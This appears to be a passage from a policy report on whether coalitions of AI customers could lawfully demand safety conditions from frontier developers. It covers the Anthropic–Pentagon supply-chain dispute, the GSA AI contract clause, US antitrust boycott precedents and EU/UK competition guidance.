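Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, as Anthropic noted in its brief to the Washington court. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and given it no fair chance to respond. The law at issue covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she concluded that Anthropic did not fit that description.

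The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in that case covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority therefore thought that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

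The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, but Judge Lin's order still blocks the broader ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings before.

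Even the Pentagon had trouble deciding how far its suppliers had to follow its refusal. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could use Claude for other clients. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they said the designation in that case did not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon has since asked some contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. A private coalition would find it harder to get thousands of suppliers to certify the same thing.

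### The "any lawful use" clause

In March 2026, while the dispute continued, GSA, the federal purchasing agency, proposed a similar demand for civilian contracts. Its draft clause would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026).

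Companies and civil liberties groups both objected to the draft. MacKenzie reports in *ARI warns GSA* that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that it could slow the government's adoption of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups said developers would struggle to comply, because training and safety measures already stop models from doing many lawful things. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, even if a government scientist had a legal reason to ask.

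GSA dropped the broad licence in its June draft, but lawyers disagreed about whether it had also dropped the rule against refusals. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA had removed the rule, while Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) treats it as one of the remaining obligations.

The final clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and GSA still plans a formal rulemaking. The clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But the broad licence was removed in June, so a supplier's ban on a particular use may no longer conflict with the clause. The Center for Democracy & Technology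 welcomed the changes, though one of its analysts told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that officials still had some room to pressure vendors politically.

The clause also gives the government some useful protection. A supplier has seven days to report changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It has 72 hours to report security incidents that may affect government data. This is close to sample condition (b), although it covers fewer kinds of incident.

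### What the dispute shows about leverage

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025. Losing that alone would probably not have swayed a fast-growing company. The threat to its business with military contractors was much larger, and Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic still refused, which suggests that a developer may reject a demand on principle even when the compliance inequality implies that it should give in.

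Anthropic's run rate had still grown more than fivefold by May, which shows how quickly other customers can make up for the loss of a prominent one. The growth doesn't show that the threat was empty, because Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month.

The Pentagon didn't need Anthropic to change, because it could get most of what it wanted from a rival. A safety coalition could also buy from another developer if one already met its condition. If none did, the coalition would need at least one developer to change how it works.

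The dispute is weaker evidence about firm-wide conditions, because it concerned how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic already gave the Pentagon different terms of use from its commercial customers, so it could have dropped the two limits for this buyer alone, as with any product-level condition. The distinction between firm-wide and product-level conditions is not entirely clear here, since the Washington judges also worried about restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude through training.

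Anthropic was less firm about training. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it dropped its rule against training more capable models without proven safety measures. It said that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A coalition that asked Anthropic alone to halt at a danger threshold, as in sample condition (d), would have to answer the same objection.

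## Would US antitrust law allow a joint safety demand?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company may normally refuse to buy from a developer for any reason, but the same refusal can be illegal if several companies agree on it. Antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic without violating it.

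Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing among competitors, "per se", meaning without asking what effect they had. They judge most others by their effects, under the "rule of reason". Under this rule, whoever sues must show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or reducing output. The members can answer that it also helped competition, and the other side can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped as much. If the harm is obvious, a court may take a "quick look" and ask the members to justify the agreement straight away.

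Buyers can violate antitrust law, just as sellers can. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act protected beet farmers from California sugar refiners who had agreed on what they would pay for beets. Buyers who force a price down may cause suppliers to produce less, which harms everyone else who wants the product. A safety condition can cost a supplier as much as a price cut, even though it doesn't set a price.

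### Why a good motive is not enough

An agreement among separate firms not to deal with another firm, or to deal only on set terms, is a group boycott. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers who wanted to stop rivals from copying their designs refused to supply shops that stocked copies. Guild members sold more than 60% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more. The guild inspected the shops and fined members that broke its rules. The Supreme Court held the scheme illegal and said it would have been illegal even if every state had outlawed copying. A pledge that uses accountants and deposits to enforce a refusal to buy looks uncomfortably similar to this scheme.

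The Court has since become more careful about condemning boycotts outright. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send insurers the patient x-rays they requested to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but still found the agreement illegal after a fairly short analysis. The dentists were withholding information their customers wanted, and the Court rejected the claim that customers were better off without it.

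The Supreme Court had rejected a safety argument more directly in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The engineers' ethics code banned competitive bidding on the theory that the cheapest bidder might design a dangerous bridge. The Court held that the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful, because Congress had already chosen competition. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks this decision may stop courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

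Safety is still relevant after this decision, however. Customers can't easily see how a developer tests its models, so a demand for published test results would help them compare developers and give developers more reason to compete on safety. The dentists, by contrast, withheld information. Sample conditions (a), a published framework, and (b), prompt notice of incidents, can be defended in the same way as published test results, and so can (c), outside testing, if the evaluators publish what they find. Condition (d), a halt at a danger threshold, is much harder to defend because its purpose is to keep a product off the market. A court might well see it as a version of the engineers' argument.

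### When a boycott is political

Some boycotts have constitutional protection. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned businesses to demand racial equality, and the merchants later won damages in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. In 1980, a federal appeals court ruled that the Sherman Act did not cover the National Organization for Women's campaign to keep conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment.

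The protection is narrower for people who stand to gain commercially. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at the city's expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that badly paid lawyers could not prepare a proper defence, and the city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court held the boycott illegal per se. It accepted that the cause might be good, but the lawyers had fixed a price and would receive the money themselves.

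An AI coalition falls somewhere between these cases. It wouldn't be asking for more money, and some members might care mainly about public safety. But businesses also want safer models because accidents could cost them money, and most boards would give that as their reason for joining. This motive makes it easier to recruit members but harder to present the coalition as a political protest. The members would face less legal risk if they jointly lobbied Congress for a law imposing the same condition, since antitrust law generally doesn't apply to joint petitions to the government.

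### Cooperatives and standards bodies

The Supreme Court was more lenient toward groups of buyers in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers bought stock through a cooperative, which expelled one of them, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific called this a group boycott. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. It observed that joint buying can give small shops savings that only large ones would otherwise get.

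Antitrust law also gives groups that write standards some latitude, provided that nobody rigs the process. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law. When it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipes paid for 230 people to join and attend its meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued and won. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict but noted that private standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and a fair procedure.

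Frontier developers that helped write a coalition's standard would be in a similar position to the steel companies. The coalition can ask developers for technical advice, but it shouldn't give them votes.

### The universities' supplier programme

The closest precedent for an AI coalition comes from the Worker Rights Consortium, the university-funded group that monitors garment factories. Under its Designated Suppliers Program, a university could add model terms to the licences that let brands such as Nike and Adidas use its name. A brand that accepted them would have to:

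- buy a set percentage of the university's clothing from factories that the Consortium had checked
- pay those factories enough to cover a living wage, which the Consortium put at about three times the prevailing wage on average
- ensure that the factories respected workers' right to unionise and bargain
- sign contracts of at least three years with them
- attach a label describing the conditions under which workers made the clothes.

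The Consortium asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a plan. Nova (2008), in *Designated Suppliers Program*, told affiliated universities that the Consortium withdrew its first request after learning that the Department would not clear the programme. The Consortium applied again under the next administration, after what Nova (2012), in *Designated Suppliers Program*, called "modest revisions" based on the Department's guidance. The new request was dated 15 December 2011, and the Department replied favourably the next day, evidently after much discussion.

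In that reply, Pozen (2011), the acting head of the Antitrust Division, acknowledged that the programme involved collective action that could affect competition. She relied on five features in deciding not to challenge it:

1. Each university and each brand could choose whether to use the terms.
2. The terms were unlikely to have much effect on how universities competed to license their names.
3. They were also unlikely to have much effect on competition in clothing sales.
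4. The factories involved probably made up a tiny part of the labour market.
5. The programme could create a new kind of competition, because shoppers would have some assurance about how workers were treated.

The Consortium's lawyers had described further safeguards in Baker & Miller's *Designated Suppliers Program for University-Licensed Products* (2011). Each university would negotiate separately and decide alone how to respond to a violation, and the universities would take no joint action against a brand that refused the terms. The brands had no say in designing the programme, and the universities did not compete with the brands or the factories. The lawyers expected retail prices for the clothes to rise by only 1–6%.

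They also explained why the programme needed many participants. A factory could not afford to triple wages for one university's sweatshirts, so enough universities had to adopt the terms to keep it busy. AI buyers face a similar problem. About 40 of the Consortium's roughly 181 affiliated universities had said they would consider taking part, but none had promised to.

An AI coalition could copy most of these features. A label showing that outsiders had tested a model might create the kind of new competition Pozen described. But the coalition would find it harder to argue that its effects were too small to matter, because it has to affect the developer's decision to succeed, and a firm-wide condition would then change the product for every other customer.

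The letter also offers limited protection. Pozen wrote only of the Department's "present" intention and assumed that the Consortium's account was accurate. The Department can still sue if a plan turns out to harm competition, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Worker Rights Consortium's Designated Suppliers Program*. Courts, state attorneys general and private companies don't have to follow the letter.

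A shared file of evaluation reports has a separate precedent in a database that the Department cleared in 2006, which let clothing companies share what they knew about factory conditions. Wiggin and Dana (2019), the law firm that requested the clearance, reports that the Department was satisfied with the database's strict controls against anticompetitive use.

### How enforcement has changed since 2024

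Companies that wanted to cooperate used to rely on federal guidelines from 2000. Under these, the agencies would generally leave a collaboration alone if its members had no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. If Anthropic and OpenAI made up the whole market, a coalition spending $5 billion would account for about 4% of their latest run rates. But this 20% safe zone never covered agreements that are illegal per se.

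The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal, and the agencies said the guidelines did not account for new technology and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, now chairs the FTC. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, including on agreements that set conditions for dealing with competitors. They were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

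Republican officials have used antitrust law against groups that pursue climate goals. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies, and their membership of climate alliances, to reduce coal production and raise coal prices. The FTC and the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the states' main arguments. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in August 2025, and Vanguard settled for $29.5 million in early 2026. Florida's attorney general also opened an investigation in 2025 into CDP, which collects RE100's data, and into a related body that approves companies' climate targets.

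BlackRock and the others are investors rather than customers, and the states still have to prove their case against the firms that haven't settled. But the states' theory could apply to condition (d). If customers pressed every frontier developer to delay its strongest models, a state could describe this as a plan to cut an entire industry's output.

A case about advertisers is closer because it involves buyers. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to agree on definitions of harmful content that brands might want to avoid. Its members said each advertiser decided for itself where to advertise. In August 2024, Elon Musk's X sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming they had organised a boycott of its platform. The federation closed GARM two days later, saying the case had drained its resources. In March 2026, a federal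 judge in Texas dismissed the suit because X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law covers.

The advertisers won about 19 months after GARM closed. A coalition can follow the law and still close because it can't afford to prove it, so any AI coalition should probably raise money for lawyers before it announces a standard.

The FTC addressed the same issue when the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic. Under an order that became final in September 2025, Omnicom may not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers can still tell Omnicom where to place their advertisements. The order came from a merger settlement, so it sets no precedent for other companies, but like Pozen's letter, it distinguishes between individual and collective refusals.

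### Would relief for developers cover buyers?

AI developers have sought antitrust protection for themselves. In September 2026, Amodei called for a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* instead reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

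OpenAI disagreed that a waiver was necessary. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, NDTV Profit reports. On the same day, Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, because he thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse".

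Officials have been more open to limited cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical details of cyberattacks, rather than prices, costs or strategic plans. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption. But an agreement on when to release models goes well beyond sharing the details of an attack, and neither man endorsed such an agreement.

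Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports legislation of this kind because fear of lawsuits may deter useful cooperation. But most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies.

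It is unclear whether the bill will pass. NDTV Profit cited a person who said it had been folded into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, described an exemption that senators had secured earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The Senate had not begun debating its version of the defence bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI.

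Even if the bill passes, it probably won't help buyers directly. A bank that uses Claude is not an AI company in the ordinary sense, and the bill protects sharing information, not refusing to buy. It could help buyers indirectly if developers shared what they knew about dangerous incidents and some of that information reached customers.

Two existing laws offer a little more protection. One is the Defense Production Act, under which the president can initiate a voluntary agreement among competitors that shields them from most antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that the agreement serves national defence and that nothing less restrictive would achieve the same purpose, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The second Trump administration has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. But President Trump has called existential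 fears about AI "a hoax", so a safety coalition can't count on him to use it on its behalf.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would suit a coalition that writes standards. Under the Act, courts must judge qualifying standards bodies by the rule of reason, and the damages those bodies can owe are limited. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. But the Act protects the body, not the companies that take part in it, so members would still be exposed to antitrust claims if they agreed to boycott a developer.

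### Three designs for an AI coalition

No court has ruled on a coalition of AI customers, so the risks in this table are estimates.

| Design | Members don't compete with each other | Members compete with each other | A member competes with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard that each buyer adopts alone | Low | Low | Moderate, if that member shapes the standard |
| Pooled purchase | Fairly low | Moderate | Fairly high |
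| Pact not to buy | Fairly high | High | Very high |

A published standard carries the least antitrust risk because each buyer remains free to ignore it. The coalition could define adequate outside testing, pay evaluators and publish their results. A hospital might then require the standard in its next contract even if a retailer did not. This approach closely follows the universities' programme.

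The way members adopt a standard could still make it an illegal agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to restrict cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew the others had received the same request and then complied. Members of an AI coalition should therefore not discuss whether they will renew their contracts or compare the prices they pay, but they can announce decisions they have already made.

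This rules out the assurance contract, because a promise to refuse a developer's models if others do the same is plainly an agreement. Without that contract, buyers lose the reassurance that enough others would join. The Consortium also gave up joint commitments and had to hope that enough universities would adopt its terms. An AI coalition would have to rely on its large founding members to adopt the standard first and say so publicly.

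A pooled purchase involves an agreement, but *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* suggests that courts will usually weigh its benefits. The members might negotiate one contract, share the cost of testing and get better terms than any could alone. If they included outside testing in the specification, a court would probably see it as part of what they were buying. The pool should let its members buy elsewhere, because a rule against that would turn it into a boycott.

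The antitrust risk grows if members compete with each other, since rival banks might use the group's meetings to discuss prices or future products. It also grows if AI makes up a large part of their costs. Banks that buy AI together would learn little about how their rivals set prices if it accounts for 2% of each bank's costs, but at 40% they would have much of their costs in common and could more easily keep their prices in line.

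An advance commitment is a relatively safe kind of pool because members who pay for new verification hardware or more evaluators are adding a purchase, and no supplier loses business. They would still need to avoid a specification that favours one company without good reason.

A pact not to buy carries the most risk, even if no member competes with the developer. A court might apply the rule of reason, because most modern per se boycott cases involve firms that tried to hurt a competitor. The members could argue that outside testing gives customers better information. But the developer could argue that the members had agreed to reject a product many of them would otherwise have bought, and that a firm-wide condition had delayed its release to buyers outside the pact.

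If the members include Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which sell competing models, the pact looks much more like a classic boycott. The coalition should keep these companies out of any decision about Anthropic.

A coalition that asks every developer for the same condition also risks helping them collude. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the retailer had organised a boycott among toymakers, each of which agreed to restrict sales to discount warehouses on condition that its rivals did too. Each developer might likewise say that it will accept a halt only if the others do. If the coalition passes these messages between them, it could be helping rivals agree on a slowdown. The coalition would be safer publishing one standard and letting each developer respond alone.

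The possible damages are large compared with what most members spend on AI. A successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses, so if the members' refusal cost the developer $500 million in profit, it could claim $1.5 billion. That is $1.5 million for each of 1,000 members, but the developer could collect all of it from a few of them. Under federal law, those few could not make the others contribute. A company that spends $5 million a year on AI is unlikely to accept this risk for a benefit it shares with everyone.

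Cities and school districts face less legal risk because a 1984 law protects local governments from antitrust damages, although a court can still order them to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The GovAI Coalition's local members therefore have more freedom than private companies to insist on common terms. Private buyers who want a pact should at least ask the Justice Department for a business review letter first. This can be slow. The Consortium got its letter almost four years after its first request failed.

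## Would EU and UK competition law allow it?

A coalition that recruits banks in Frankfurt or London must comply with EU or UK competition law as well as American law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition "by object" or by effect. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful by its nature, as price-fixing is, so the authorities don't have to prove its effects on the market. This resembles the American per se rule. For other agreements, the authorities must show actual or likely harm, for example to prices, quality or innovation.

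A restrictive agreement is void unless the companies can show that it meets four conditions in Article 101(3):

1. It brings efficiency gains, which can include better products and more innovation as well as lower costs.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the gains.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to those gains.
4. It doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

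The UK kept a very similar ban and similar conditions in its Competition Act 1998 after it left the EU.

Article 101 covers only "undertakings", meaning bodies engaged in economic activity. In *FENIN* (2006), the EU's highest court held that the bodies running Spain's public health service were not undertakings when they bought supplies for care that was publicly funded and free to patients. A European city that buys AI to process benefit claims is probably in the same position, so public buyers may have more freedom than companies to insist on common terms.

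### Buying together

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) distinguish joint purchasing from buyer cartels. In joint purchasing, a group negotiates openly with a supplier on its members' behalf. In a buyer cartel, the members fix a term among themselves and then negotiate separately, or tell each other how their separate negotiations are going. The Commission treats buyer cartels as restrictions by object, whatever their members' market share.

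The advice for the EU is almost the opposite of the American advice. The universities' clothing programme reassured US officials partly because each university would negotiate alone. In the EU, companies that agree to insist on outside testing and then negotiate separately could look more like a cartel than companies that appoint one negotiator. That negotiator should tell the developer that it represents a group, and the members should put their rules in a written agreement.

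Joint purchasing is unlikely to give members market power if together they account for no more than 15% of purchases in the market where they buy and no more than 15% of sales in the market where they sell. The $5 billion coalition accounts for about 4% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined run rate, so it could grow to almost $20 billion before it reached 15%. The limit on sales is easier to exceed, for example if the coalition included three banks that together held 40% of a country's mortgages. The Commission would then look more closely at the agreement but wouldn't presume it was harmful.

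The Commission also worries that powerful buyers will discourage suppliers from investing. It sees less risk when suppliers are powerful too, with products that customers need and can't easily replace. Frontier developers fit that description fairly well.

During joint negotiations, members may threaten to temporarily stop buying the product under discussion. A lasting refusal is a "vertical boycott", which the European Commission says does not generally restrict competition by object. Its example is an agreement to drop suppliers because of "particular product characteristics, production processes or working conditions". Training and testing are part of how a developer produces a model, so a refusal to buy untested models seems to fit this example. The refusal could still be illegal because of its effects.

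An agreement designed to shut out a member's competitor is a restriction by object, so Google should stay out of any decision to refuse Claude, as it should under US law.

### When a common standard is safe

The guidelines have a separate chapter on agreements with sustainability goals. Competitors may, for instance, agree to buy only inputs that suppliers have made sustainably. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all six of these conditions:

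1. The process for setting the standard is transparent and open to all interested competitors.
2. Companies that don't want to take part have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants may apply stricter standards of their own.
4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Outsiders can use the standard on fair terms, and can adopt it later.
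6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

A standard that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but it needs an individual assessment.

One of the Commission's hypothetical examples resembles an AI coalition. Companies selling 85% of the EU's clothing agree to buy only from producers that pay a minimum wage, and workers' wages rise by 20%. Wages are about 30% of the cost of making a shirt, so the factory price rises by at most 6%. After the brands add their margins, the shop price rises by at most 2%, and surveys find no significant change. The Commission concludes that the agreement falls outside the ban, even though it covers most of the market.

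The same reasoning would help AI buyers. If Anthropic raised its prices by about 1% to cover the cost of meeting the condition in the worked example, costs would rise by about 0.02% for a bank that spent 2% of its budget on AI.

Companies can also share a database of suppliers' practices if nobody has to act on it. Sharing evaluation reports would therefore carry little risk, at least if safety counts as sustainability. But if companies agree to pressure competitors not to sell products that fall short of the standard, the Commission treats that agreement as a restriction by object. A coalition of banks should therefore be careful about naming rivals that declined to join, especially if it urges them to withdraw services built on untested models.

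### Benefits to people outside the market

If a standard does restrict competition, the companies must show that it leaves consumers in the affected market no worse off. The simplest benefit is a better product, such as organic vegetables that taste better. Consumers may also value what a product does for others, for example when they pay more for a washing liquid that pollutes less. Companies can use surveys to measure this, though people may overstate how much they would pay.

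The guidelines also recognise collective benefits, which people receive whether or not they value them when choosing a product. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so the Commission would count their share of that benefit. It would not count cleaner water near a cotton field as a collective benefit to Europeans who buy clothes made from the cotton, because they live elsewhere. The companies must identify who benefits, and show that these people substantially overlap with the consumers who bear the cost and that those consumers' share of the benefit outweighs the harm to them.

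Suppose outside testing costs 100 million European users of AI €200 million a year and prevents accidents that would cost the EU's 450 million people €1 billion. If everyone benefits equally, the users' share is about €222 million, slightly more than they pay. If only 50 million users bore the same total cost, their share would be €111 million and the agreement would fail, even though the total benefit would still be five times the cost. It would fail by much more if the €1 billion were spread over the world's 8 billion people, because 100 million users would then receive only €12.5 million.

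This rule is a serious problem for a coalition concerned with catastrophic risk, because much of the benefit would go to people who live outside Europe or are not yet born. The coalition would also have to support its claims with evidence and discount future benefits. The Commission accepts evidence without precise figures if it shows a clear benefit to consumers, but a small reduction in the chance of a disaster is hard to demonstrate.

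Some companies find the guidelines too uncertain to rely on. In a column for PYMNTS (2023), a Brussels competition lawyer wrote that some companies had said publicly that the new text discouraged them from any sustainability cooperation with competitors.

### Buyers who asked the Commission first

In December 2024, APM Terminals (part of the shipping group Maersk) and other port operators proposed to buy battery-electric vehicles for moving containers. According to A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025), the vehicles cost more than diesel ones and different manufacturers' chargers were incompatible. The operators wanted to pool part of their future demand and agree on minimum technical specifications, including for charging. Manufacturers could then predict demand better.

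The Commission replied in July 2025 that the port operators' plan to buy equipment jointly raised no competition concerns if they kept to certain safeguards. The operators had limited the volume they would buy jointly and made participation open and voluntary, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*. The guidance supports an AI coalition's pooled purchase of verification hardware, which would also combine demand for something that individual buyers hesitate to order. It offers less support for demanding that a developer change how it trains its models.

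On the same day, the Commission approved a plan by carmakers to negotiate together for licences to patents that any company following certain technical standards has to use. The carmakers' share was below 15% in the licensing market but above 15% in the market where they sold their own products (Arnold & Porter, 2025), so exceeding one of the two 15% limits didn't stop the plan. Patent owners could refuse to negotiate with the group, and a developer should probably have the same freedom with a buyer coalition.

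### Fairtrade, WWF and the UK's climate exception

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023 and invited companies to ask for informal opinions. It gave its first that December, on a Fairtrade Foundation plan for retailers to commit to buying certain volumes of Fairtrade products for a set period. The CMA accepted that these commitments limited the retailers' commercial freedom but found them necessary for the scheme to work, according to Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance*. An AI coalition could make a similar argument for a five-year commitment to pay for evaluators.

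The CMA's second opinion concerned a proposal by the conservation charity WWF-UK. Competing supermarkets would require suppliers responsible for at least 80% (up from a target of 50%) of each supermarket's supply-chain emissions to set science-based net-zero targets, according to the CMA. The supermarkets would set common deadlines and offer incentives such as preferred payment terms, Linklaters reports.

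In March 2024 the CMA said it did not expect to take enforcement action. According to HSF Kramer (2024), it told the supermarkets to listen to suppliers and come back to it if they received credible evidence of serious problems. Some American officials are more hostile to such targets. Florida, for example, opened an investigation into the body that approves them.

The WWF proposal resembles an AI coalition because competing buyers asked suppliers to change how they run their whole business. But asking suppliers to set a target is a fairly mild demand, closer to asking them to publish a safety framework (sample condition (a)) than to asking for outside testing.

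Ashurst notes that this was the first opinion to use the CMA's more permissive approach to climate agreements. Under this approach, the CMA counts benefits to all UK consumers, whereas for most environmental agreements it counts benefits to consumers in the affected market, much as the Commission does. The CMA justified the exception by citing the scale of the threat from climate change, public concern about it and the UK's binding commitments to cut emissions.

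Advocates of AI safety could make the first two arguments, but Parliament has not set a legal target for AI risk comparable to the one for emissions. In any case, the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so a coalition concerned about dangerous models would have to rely on ordinary UK competition law. The CMA's general guidance on joint purchasing is similar to the Commission's.

### Does AI safety count as sustainability?

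The EU definition is much broader. The European Commission describes sustainable development as meeting today's needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Its list of goals, which it says is not complete, includes human rights, resilient infrastructure and innovation, healthy food and animal welfare. A standard that makes a catastrophic accident less likely would protect human life and future generations. The Commission also explains that companies may need to cooperate when some of the harm from a product falls on people who neither make nor buy it, as it does in AI accidents.

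On the other hand, the definition refers to how society uses its resources, and the list, which draws on the United Nations' development goals, doesn't include AI safety. If preventing any serious harm counted as sustainability, most product safety would count too, and the chapter would have few limits. The Commission also warns that companies cannot escape the ban just by invoking a sustainability goal.

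The wording does not settle whether AI safety is included. The argument for including it seems slightly stronger, because a text that covers animal welfare is hard to confine to natural resources. That argument is strongest for conditions that protect human rights, such as tests for discrimination. A coalition could ask the Commission, which offers guidance on "novel or unresolved questions".

Whether AI safety counts as sustainability matters most for a common standard that members promise to follow in separate negotiations. If it doesn't count, the members lose the protection of the six conditions and may look like a buyer cartel. The question matters less for joint purchasing, where the rules don't require a sustainability goal, and for vertical boycotts, where the Commission's statement uses sustainability only as an example.

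### Incident notice and outside testing

Sample condition (b), notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, should raise few competition concerns. The coalition could publish it as an optional contract clause. The Commission gives the example of standard terms that electricity suppliers use in about 80% of their contracts, and considers them unlikely to restrict competition because they are voluntary and don't concern prices. Complying with the clause would also cost too little to affect prices much.

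Condition (c), outside testing before release, needs more care. The coalition could let any buyer join, publish the standard and allow members to demand more. With 4% of AI purchases, it would be well below the 20% limit in that market, though banks in the coalition might together exceed the limit in the banking market. If they did, the coalition would have to show that the standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The testing fees would be small, but a long delay could deprive customers of a better model.

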